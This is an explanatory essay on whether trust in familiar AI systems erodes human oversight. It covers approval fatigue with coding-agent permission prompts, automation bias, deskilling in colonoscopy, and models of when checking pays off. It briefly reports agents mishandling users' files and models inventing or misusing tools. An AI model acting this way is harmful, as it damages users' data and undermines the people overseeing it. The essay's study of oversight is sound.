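# Does Trust in Familiar AI Systems Weaken Human Oversight?

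## The question, and the kinds of trust and oversight involved

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means watching what an AI system does and being able to correct, stop or refuse it. The reviewer who does this may be a doctor, a driver, a programmer or a paid rater, and is often someone who uses the same system every day and has seen it get most things right. Researchers disagree about how that experience affects reviewers. It may lead them to trust the system in a way that makes them more likely to miss mistakes, or it may teach them where checking is worthwhile.

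Suppose a programmer has told a coding agent to repair a failing test. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line.) Before the agent runs a command or changes a file, it shows her a permission prompt, a request to approve that one action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the AI company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked this way by default. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on most of its plans so that an automated check makes the decision instead.

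By mid-afternoon, a programmer has approved forty-nine harmless requests from an AI agent, such as listing a folder or running a test. The fiftieth is to run `python3 setup.py`. It looks just as routine, but the command only names a script, and approving it will run whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files, gives this same command as an example of a prompt that shows an instruction but hides its effect. To find out what she is approving, the programmer would have to open the script and read it. That would take a few minutes, and checking the previous forty-nine requests would have revealed no harm, so she approves this one without reading the script.

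She may have clicked because she believes the agent knows what it is doing, or because the prompt gave her nothing she could usefully check. She may also have approval fatigue, which means she pays less attention after a long run of approval requests. In 80 of those 290 reports, the users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session.

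### Four places where people oversee AI

Human oversight of AI is usually called "human in the loop", a phrase that covers very different jobs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, points out that one person may approve a plan, another may watch a system run, and a third may inspect the finished work or investigate after an accident. Four settings matter most for this question.

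The programmer is a user approving an agent's actions. Most large agent platforms have some version of her approval prompt. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, they have converged on agents that pause before consequential actions and resume only after a person makes an explicit, recorded decision.

A radiologist reading a scan on which software has marked a suspected tumour is a professional reviewing a recommendation. She makes the decision, and she can check the software's answer against the scan itself.

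Operators monitoring a deployed system have a harder job, because the system acts without waiting for them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines two such cases: drivers using Tesla's Autopilot and crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system. If a driver looks away, the car keeps going, so doing nothing has the same effect as approving what the car does.

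Raters work furthest from the consequences of their decisions. Developers pay them to score a model's outputs, then adjust the model towards the outputs that people rate highly or approve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this training on human feedback as the principal way of making general-purpose models helpful and harmless. A rater who approves a bad answer does no immediate damage, but the approval is used to train the next version of the model.

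Everyone on this list except the rater is both the user and the reviewer. Factories have traditionally separated these roles by having an inspector, who has no use for the part, pass or fail what a worker makes. When an AI agent does the work, the person who requested it becomes the inspector by default, since nobody else sees the session. Paying a second person to check would cancel much of the saving that made the agent attractive.

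The arrangement gives reviewers a reason not to check carefully. Permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Each careful check delays the developer's own work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) criticizes the makers of agents for judging their products mostly on speed, accuracy and throughput and treating oversight as a separate matter, which gives them little reason to design around the problem.

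### Trust, reliance, deference and calibration

In everyday speech, "she trusts the software" can describe what someone thinks or what she does. Automation researchers usually call the first trust and the second reliance. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that something or someone will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. For an AI system, this is the belief that it will do the task well. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output.

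Trust makes reliance more likely, but Lee and See stress that it does not determine reliance. Workload and a person's confidence in her own ability also matter. Someone may trust an automated aid and still not use it, because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a programmer who thinks her agent is sloppy may still approve its work late on a Friday, and her approval log would look just like that of a colleague who thinks the agent is superb. Any study that infers trust from behaviour alone has this problem.

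Deference is narrower than reliance and means adopting the system's answer in place of one's own judgement, with little or no independent checking. A radiologist who reads a scan, forms a view and then finds that the software's result matches it has relied on the software to some degree but has not deferred to it. She would be deferring if she looked only at the spot the software marked before signing off.

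Trust in a system is not a fault if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the system is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's abilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of distrust is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

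Trust also has to be calibrated for each task. A coding agent that is right 97% of the time overall may be right almost always when it searches files but much less often when it alters a database. A user who trusts it "97%" for both tasks is right about the average but poorly prepared to review the database change. She lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, which is trust that distinguishes between the different things a system does.

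### Automation bias and automation complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence. It produces two kinds of error, and Kahn and colleagues give an example of each.

People make an error of commission when they follow wrong output. The UK Post Office wrongfully prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches, for embezzlement because a faulty accounting system showed money missing. The system was not AI, but the case is relevant because officials preferred to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves despite substantial evidence of system errors.

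In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In the first fatal US accident involving Autopilot, in 2016, the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky and did not warn the driver, who did not see the trailer either. Investigators found that he had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

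Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. Weeks before that crash, Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested Autopilot and wrote in an email that he had become so comfortable that he drove past his exits while "immersed in emails or calls". Nobody was hurt. Complacency is a state of attention, and it can last for years without visible harm, until the system fails and the person monitoring it makes an error of omission. Errors of commission can happen without complacency, because a person can read a system's answer with full attention, notice the evidence against it, and still accept the answer.

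Research on complacency and research on automation bias developed separately. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) tried to combine the two ideas in a single theory based on attention. They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention, which complicates explanations based on trust alone.

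Bengio and colleagues conclude that automation bias has carried over to new AI tools, with evidence from medical diagnosis and other fields, and that its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. They highlight a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, and those with more favourable attitudes towards AI also corrected fewer. The experiment therefore provides evidence for two explanations, reluctance to make an effort and trust in AI, which call for different remedies. Making corrections easier suits the first, while cognitive forcing is a better candidate for the second. Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think first, for example by recording their own answer before they see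 the AI's.

### What an approval rate can and cannot show

A reviewer's approval rate is a poor guide to whether they are doing their job, but organisations usually look at it first because software logs it automatically. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 30 are flawed, and three reviewers each go through all 1,000.

| Reviewer | Outputs approved | Flaws caught (of 30) | Sound outputs rejected (of 970) |
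|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 970 | 30 | 0 |
| Catches half the flaws, with some false alarms | 970 | 15 | 15 |
| Rejects 3% at random | about 970 | about 1 | about 29 |

All three reviewers approve 97% of outputs. The random reviewer rejects about 30 outputs, but these include on average only 3% of the flawed ones, or 0.9 flawed outputs. There is a 40% chance that this reviewer catches none.

In general, let *f* be the share of outputs with flaws, *c* the share of flaws the reviewer catches, and *r* the share of sound outputs she wrongly rejects. Then

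approval rate = 1 − *f* × *c* − (1 − *f*) × *r*

If *f* is 3%, an approval rate of 97% is compatible with any value of *c* from 0 to 1, as long as *r* changes slightly to compensate. Outside a worked example, nobody knows *f* either. If 100 of the 1,000 outputs had flaws, a reviewer who approved 97% of the outputs would have let at least 70 of the flawed ones through.

If we know roughly how common flaws are, the approval rate limits how many a reviewer can have caught. A reviewer who approves 995 of the 1,000 outputs can have caught at most five of the 30 flaws. One who approves all 1,000 has caught none, and is quite possibly rubber-stamping, which means approving outputs without examining them. Anthropic reports that its users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but that rate alone is consistent with either careful or careless review.

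*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, recommends a better measure, which is to mix planted errors (outputs known to be bad) into the stream that reviewers approve and count how many they catch. This works because whoever plants the errors knows the right answer. If 50 were added to the example above, the perfect reviewer would catch all 50 and the random one would catch one or two. However, the test covers only the kinds of mistake somebody thought to plant, and reviewers who suspect a test may look harder than usual.

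The same framework recommends that organisations track how long reviewers spend on each item. A very short time reveals a careless review, since nobody can read a 400-line change in two seconds, but a long time doesn't prove a careful one, because a reviewer can look at a change for ten minutes without taking it in. Overrides are also useful if someone later checks whether they were right. All 30 of the perfect reviewer's rejections would be justified, compared with about one in 30 of the random reviewer's. But a reviewer who rejected one obvious failure and approved the other 29 would also have made only justified rejections. Of the three measures, only planting errors directly measures how many a reviewer misses.

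Evidence of this quality from ordinary work is scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most research on oversight is either conceptual argument or controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. The paper instead examines how developers supervise software agents on the job.

### Why the question presses harder now, and three answers to it

The amount of work behind each approval has grown quickly. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts this at about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, added in August 2025. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with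 its current tasks. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were becoming harder to measure as they grew.

These figures measure how difficult the tasks are, not how long an agent works on them. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a reviewer can receive several hours' worth of human work well before she could have produced it herself. When a task is as long as the model's own figure, the model fails about half the time, and the reviewer can't tell at a glance whether it has. METR can score the results because it chose tasks with checkable answers. Much professional work has no such answers, so the reviewer has to judge whether it is right. The same models fail much less often on shorter tasks,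 and that kind of record builds trust.

There are three competing views of what happens next. The first is that trust weakens oversight, because people check a system less closely the longer it goes on being right, and eventually miss a serious mistake. The second is that checking reliable AI less is sensible, because attention is limited and people should focus it where errors are likely. The third is that working conditions and rules matter more than trust, because a reviewer with too many prompts, too little time or no real power to refuse will approve bad work whatever she thinks of the system.

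## The view that trust wears oversight down

The claim that trust weakens oversight is a claim about change over time. A reviewer may check carefully in her first week with an AI system and carelessly in her sixth month, and people who hold this view blame the months of good results in between. Their argument has five steps:

1. A system that performs well raises its user's trust. She sees it get one task after another right and comes to expect the same of the next.
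2. As her trust rises, she checks less. Checking takes time, and she expects to find nothing.
3. Checking less erodes her skill at the task and her awareness of the situation. She gets less practice, and she no longer knows what the system did an hour ago or why.
4. When the system fails, she is more likely to miss it, because she didn't look or because she looked and couldn't tell.
5. A failure she misses does not lower her trust. As far as she knows, the system got another task right.

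The argument describes a loop, because step 5 leads back to step 1. In the earlier example, 30 of every 1,000 outputs are flawed. A reviewer who catches all 30 sees 30 failures, but one who catches only a tenth of them sees three failures and 997 apparent successes. In general, the failure rate a reviewer observes is *f* × *c*, where *f* is the share of outputs that are flawed and *c* is the share of those flawed outputs she catches. Checking less carefully therefore makes the system look more reliable to her, so she sees less reason to check.

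The loop breaks when failures become obvious without review. If an agent's change stops a program from running, the programmer finds out within minutes whether or not she reviewed it, and her trust should fall. The argument is therefore strongest for mistakes that stay hidden, such as a security hole in working code or a growth that a doctor misses and that causes no symptoms for years.

### Bainbridge's ironies

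The idea that checking less erodes skill is much older than modern AI. Bainbridge set it out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mostly about process plants, where operators supervise continuous industrial processes from a control room.

She begins with the designer, who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as he can. The operator is left with whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate. In practice, he has to watch the automatic controls and take over if they fail.

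Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with very few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has since spent his time watching the controls may have become a beginner again. He has to take over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual.

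The operator also needs to understand how the process behaves. People build that understanding by controlling the process and seeing the results, and they recall it easily only if they use it often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Even an operator who understands a process well needs to know its current state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process is doing. When automatic controls fail suddenly, the operator has no time for this and must act on very little information.

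Bainbridge thinks people are bad at watching the controls. She cites research on vigilance showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the controls instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working, and operators don't monitor a system well when it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

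A company may install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. He can't follow its calculations as fast as it makes them, so he can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see how he could tell which ones to accept. Bainbridge calls this kind of checking "an impossible task". She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

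Trust plays only a small part in Bainbridge's argument. An operator who distrusts the controls but has orders to leave them alone will lose his skills just as quickly as one who trusts them. She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Those operators chose to do the work themselves and presumably stayed in practice. Her paper supports the claim that people lose skills they don't use, but offers much less evidence on whether trust makes them stop using those skills.

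### Two experiments from the 1990s

Well before modern AI, psychologists began using simple flight simulators to measure how people monitor automation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance.

Forty people each completed four 30-minute sessions on a personal computer. They steered by hand to keep a target in position and managed their fuel, while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The share it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

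After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using automation whose reliability kept changing. Some of the constant automation was consistently poor, so a good record can't be the whole explanation. A steady record, good or bad, seems to have led people to stop looking. This fits the first two steps of the argument only loosely, because in those steps success dulls attention.

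Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people whose only task was to monitor the system. These participants caught failures very efficiently, and variations in reliability made no difference. In this experiment, reliable automation made people complacent only when they also had other tasks to do.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the other founding experiment in 1999. They tested whether people with an automated aid miss things they would have noticed without one. Skitka describes the design and results in *Automation*, her final report to NASA.

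Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention, and had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. There were 100 of these events. Half the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and other instruments were always accurate.

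The aid was silent for six of the events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it was silent about, or about 41%, while students without it missed an average of 0.18, or 3%. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though an instrument they knew to be accurate contradicted each one. Only one student followed none of them.

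The averages below show how many events students in each group handled correctly.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events for which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events for which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Aviation Today (2000) wrote that the gap between people with and without automated aids should raise alarm about cockpit design. But the aided students did better overall, because the aid was right so often. The aid is worth having if all 100 events matter equally, but if the events it misses are the ones that crash the plane, 11 more correct responses to routine events hardly make up for them.

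The students' opinions of the aid count against the view that trust was to blame. The aid announced 94% of events, but when Skitka asked afterwards, the students who had used it estimated on average that it had announced only 81%. If anything, they trusted the aid too little. They still relied on it too much, watching the gauges much less closely than students who had no aid, even though by their own estimate it missed almost one event in five.

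The aided students did not seem to be using the attention they saved for anything else. They followed the target no more accurately than the unaided students, and reported that the work was just as difficult and took as much effort.

### An explanation based on attention

If people can check a system too little without trusting it too much, something besides their opinion of it must be reducing their checking. Parasuraman and Manzey argue in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that the main factor is how people divide their attention.

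A person doing several tasks at once can't watch everything. If she has to use a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while an automated aid monitors a gauge, she looks at the gauge less often and eventually misses a failure, a pattern known as complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias, which researchers had usually treated as a flaw in decision-making, depends on similar attentional processes. In Skitka's experiment, a student who follows the aid's instruction without looking at the gauge makes an error of commission, but she may never have weighed the instruction against the gauge reading.

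This explains why the people who only had to monitor the system in the 1993 experiment did so well, because nothing else competed for their attention. It also explains how Skitka's students could doubt the aid and still rely on it. A person can think a system is mediocre and still leave it alone while she deals with something more urgent.

Trust still matters in this account because what people expect from a system affects where they look. But it is only one of several influences on attention, so a reviewer with a low opinion of the system can still miss errors. In the research that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, both beginners and experts became complacent, and simple practice did not overcome this. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals.

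### Bainbridge's argument applied to AI agents

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi apply the older research to AI agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that prolonged use of agents weakens the attention, critical judgement and expertise that people need to supervise them.

They argue that agents are harder to supervise than earlier machines. A plant operator watches a fixed set of instruments and can learn what each should read. Someone using an agent has to follow plans, reasoning and tool use that appear faster than she can read them, and there is often no single correct version to compare the finished work with.

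People take shortcuts when they check an AI system's work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which users took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. Experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts work most of the time, so people have little reason to give them up.

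The paper expresses particular concern about people who learn a task with an agent from the start, because they may never acquire the skills to check its work. Experts face a milder version of this problem when they work slightly outside their field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in a programming language she doesn't know. It also warns that careless approvals could shape how developers train later models.

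It is a position paper, and its evidence is uneven. Some of it consists of developers' reports of boredom. The paper also cites a study that recorded electrical activity in the brain (EEG) and found reduced connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. This finding falls well short of showing that a reviewer misses more errors.

The slogan also does not distinguish between doing less of a task and supervising someone else who does it. Bainbridge's operator lost his skills because he no longer practised controlling the plant, not because he watched it. A newspaper editor can spend twenty years checking other people's articles without obviously getting worse at it, and may well improve. The thesis is more convincing for a programmer who used to write code and now only approves it than for someone whose job has always been inspection.

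Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the objection that people will adapt. On this view, the effects are real but modest, and will shrink as users gain experience, just as people learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. If so, systems designed around today's findings would address a temporary problem.

They reply that search engines are a poor comparison. A search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, so the user must follow a long plan as the agent carries it out. They point out that users already report trouble staying attentive. They also doubt that people have time to adapt, because agents are changing so quickly, and cite research in which improving a model's reasoning made it more likely to invent tools or misuse real ones.

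The reports of trouble don't answer the objection, which is that people are having trouble now but will adapt. The difference between search engines and agents is a better reply, and the loop makes it stronger. People learn how far to trust a tool from the mistakes they notice. Someone who clicks on a bad search result usually finds out at once, because the page doesn't contain what she wanted. But she learns nothing from an agent's mistake if she never discovers it, however many years of experience she has. Adaptation is therefore much more plausible for failures that users can see than for those they can't.

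### Unwilling to check, or unable

According to this view, trust can wear oversight down in two ways. A reviewer may become unwilling to check, though she would still find a mistake if she looked properly, or she may become unable to see the mistake even when she does look properly.

The flight-simulator experiments were too short to test whether people lose skills such as reading a gauge. Parasuraman and colleagues saw complacency after about 20 minutes, and Skitka's students flew for little more than an hour in total. To measure skill loss, researchers have to compare people's unaided work before and after a long period of using AI.

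Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues made this comparison at four Polish clinics in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera, partly to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

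The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, and compared those from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies with the software available, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for an average of almost 28 years.

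Before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% (145 of 648). Chance alone is unlikely to explain this fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

Something other than AI may have caused the result. The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software, and the researchers acknowledge that their design is open to selection bias and confounding. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the season, the mix of patients or an existing trend could also explain the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*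 (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

A heavier workload is another possible cause. The paper counts 795 eligible colonoscopies in the period before the software arrived and 1,382 in the period after, including those done with AI. If the same doctors did most of the extra work, they may have been more tired or hurried, and detection could have fallen for reasons unrelated to trust or skill.

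Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. The software was off, so they couldn't have been deferring to it, but they may have got used to waiting for it to mark growths on the screen and so searched less actively without it. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the research, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance on AI was partly to blame. Three months seems a short time to lose a skill built over decades, but it is long enough to pick up a bad habit. We can't tell from detection rates alone whether the doctors lost skill or just searched less actively.

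A newer trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

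| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly differently after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain of about four points largely disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each examination. The three who had found the fewest growths before AI performed only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The study therefore found no evidence that the doctors had lost skill or learned anything lasting from the software.

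Pedersen and colleagues planned their trial in advance and followed doctors for longer than the Polish researchers did, which makes their result harder to dismiss as an accident of timing. But it doesn't refute the Polish finding. The experienced doctors found no more growths with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The Norwegian measure also left out growths smaller than 5 millimetres. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors there may mainly have been missing less serious growths, some of them below that size.

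The evidence so far that people check automated systems less closely is much stronger than the evidence that they lose the ability to check. But both colonoscopy studies followed doctors who had learned the job without AI. Every Norwegian doctor had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. Bainbridge warned about the next generation, who would supervise the machines without ever having done the work by hand, and neither study included anyone like that.

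## The view that checking less is a sensible response to reliable AI

Checking takes time that a reviewer could spend on something else. A programmer who stops inspecting her agent's file listings can read its database changes properly, and a doctor who skims routine results has more time for the patient whose result is odd. If a system has been right thousands of times at one task, checking it as closely as on the first day wastes attention. A user who checks less may have learned where the mistakes are, and experienced users of coding agents do interrupt them more often than beginners do.

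People seem to consider effort and stakes when deciding whether to check an AI system's output. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites research in which participants engaged more with the output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. It treats skimming a code change as a decision that weighs effort against benefit, and shallow review as rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. But people can misjudge how remote those consequences are, so defenders of this view need a way to work out how much checking is right.

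Without a standard for how often people should check a system, a missed failure is weak evidence of complacency. A driver who glances at her mirrors every few seconds will sometimes miss a car, but watching them constantly would keep her from watching the road ahead. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how people in a flight simulation should divide their gaze among several tasks when a machine handles one of them. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently. They became more efficient over time, however, which does not fit the idea that complacency was to blame. The model also counts against checking reliable systems less, because the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was.

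### When a check is worth its cost

The case for checking less rests on a simple rule. Check an output when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the output has a flaw, *d* is the chance that checking catches it, *L* is the loss avoided by catching it, and *c* is the cost of checking. (In the approval-rate formula, *f* and *c* stood for what are now *p* and *d*.)

Suppose a check costs $3 of a reviewer's time and catches half of all flaws, and each flaw she catches saves $500. If 2% of outputs are flawed, a check is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $500 = $5 on average, so she should check. A check breaks even when 1.2% of outputs are flawed, so if the system improves until only 0.5% are, a check is worth $1.25 and she should stop.

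| Flawed outputs | Value of a check | Check? | Loss from missed flaws, per output | Loss plus cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $5.00 | Yes | $5.00 | $8.00 |
| 1.1% | $2.75 | No | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 0.5% | $1.25 | No | $2.50 | $2.50 |

Once the reviewer stops checking, she misses every flaw, but the expected loss per output still falls from $5 with the old system to $2.50 with the better one. She also saves $3 of her time. Her approval rate would be 100%, which normally suggests rubber-stamping but would be the right rate here.

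In the middle row, a system just good enough to leave unchecked causes $5.50 of damage per output, which is more than a worse system that somebody still checks. Under the rule, it should still go unchecked, because the $3 saved on checking outweighs the extra 50 cents of damage. That is fine if the same person saves the $3 and suffers the damage.

A reviewer can also stop checking because checks have become expensive, even if the system is no more reliable than before. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling while the cost of verifying it is rising, partly because expert time is scarce and feedback takes longer to arrive. It predicts pressure to deploy AI without verification and let hidden risks build up. Suppose that checking a long piece of an agent's work takes $100 of an expert's time. With the other numbers unchanged, a reviewer following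 the rule wouldn't check even if 30% of outputs were flawed, because a check would be worth only $75. The expected loss would be $150 per output, and the sensible response may be not to use the system at all. The rule leaves out the option of doing the work some other way, because it only compares checking an output with accepting it unchecked.

The case for checking less is more complicated for agents, because an early mistake can ruin every later step. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modelled when an agent should ask for confirmation to finish a task correctly in the least time. In a test with 48 people, the model's intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 people preferred them. Existing agents mostly left confirmation to the end, so the efficient policy in this case was to check more often. But checking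 can also become too frequent, and one participant in an earlier, smaller study said she would rather do the task herself than check every step.

### How long to check, and how to earn the right to stop

The rule treats checking as all or nothing, but reviewers also decide how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search. If a flaw is present and takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

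1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

Each extra minute of checking is less useful than the one before. The reviewer should stop when she expects another minute to save less than a minute of trouble later.

In Lijo's example, a flaw takes an average of five minutes to find and ten minutes to repair, while a missed flaw costs 600 minutes. It then pays to keep checking until the chance that the draft still contains an undetected flaw falls to 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. His formula gives these results:

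| Drafts with a flaw | Minutes spent checking each draft | Drafts that still have a flaw afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% |

When the system improves from 10% flawed drafts to 2%, this reviewer cuts her checking by almost two-thirds and lets through exactly as many flaws as before. As Lijo puts it, "A better model makes the work faster, not cleaner." So if an AI system gets better and the number of errors reaching customers stays the same, that doesn't prove that trust has made reviewers careless. (The exact tie between the first two rows depends on the search formula. With other formulas, the rate of missed flaws drifts somewhat.)

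All of this assumes that the reviewer knows how often the system is wrong, but people's trust in a system tends to be a poor match for its reliability. Suppose 10% of drafts are flawed but she believes that only 1% are. She spends about 12 minutes less on each draft and looks more productive, but she loses 33.5 minutes per draft overall once the missed flaws are counted. If she instead overestimates the error rate tenfold, she loses only about seven minutes. A reviewer who isn't sure how reliable a system is should therefore lean towards checking too much.

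Lijo tested this with an AI model that checked short briefs against company filings. When he told the model that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The experiment didn't test people, but it suggests that a false belief about reliability can undermine a review even without boredom or a long shift.

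A reviewer can learn the error rate only by checking. Lijo calculates that to be 95% confident the rate is below 0.85%, the reviewer would need to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no flaws. In the $500 example, where the break-even point is 1.2%, she would need about 250. Both figures assume that an audit finds every flaw. If she relies on her ordinary checks, which catch only half, the 250 rises to about 500. Few people check that many drafts before they start to relax, and a clean record at searching files doesn't show that an AI is reliable at altering databases.

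### Losses that the reviewer doesn't see

In the worked example, every flaw costs $500, but real losses often vary widely. Suppose one flaw in 1,000 costs $10 million and the rest still cost $500. The average loss per flaw rises to about $10,500, and a check on the system with 0.5% flawed outputs is worth about $26 instead of $1.25, so the reviewer should start checking again.

She is unlikely to learn this from experience. A $10 million flaw occurs once in 200,000 outputs, so a reviewer who handles 1,000 a month would wait more than 16 years, on average, to encounter one. Until then, she will have reason to think that flaws cost $500 and that checking wastes money. The $26 figure also assumes that her check catches half of the $10 million flaws. If it catches only one in 20, the check is worth $3.75, barely more than it costs.

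A defender of checking less can reply that users should save their checks for outputs that could do serious damage. This is a good reply when the danger is visible beforehand, as with a command to delete a database, but it doesn't help with a dangerous script that looks routine.

Losses may also fall on other people. If a flaw costs $500 but the reviewer bears only $200 of that, a check on the 2% system is worth $2 to her and costs her $3. She skips it, although it would save $5 overall. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build a mathematical model of this conflict between a worker and the institution that employs her. Their worker has no psychological bias, and in the main version of the model she knows exactly how reliable the AI is. She can still delegate too much and verify too little from the institution's point of view, but only when her stakes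 in success and failure differ from the institution's.

Huang and colleagues also find that behaviour changes abruptly. A slight difference in a worker's ability to spot errors, or in the AI's quality, can lead her to delegate a task she would otherwise do herself, or to accept a result she would otherwise verify. Oversight may therefore stop after a modest upgrade, rather than fade gradually and give managers time to react.

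The share of flawed outputs, *p*, can change too. A model update or a new kind of task may raise it from 0.5% back to 2%. Checking would then be worthwhile, but a reviewer who has stopped checking has no easy way to find out. The rule doesn't account for this because it counts only the flaws a check catches, not the information a check provides about the system.

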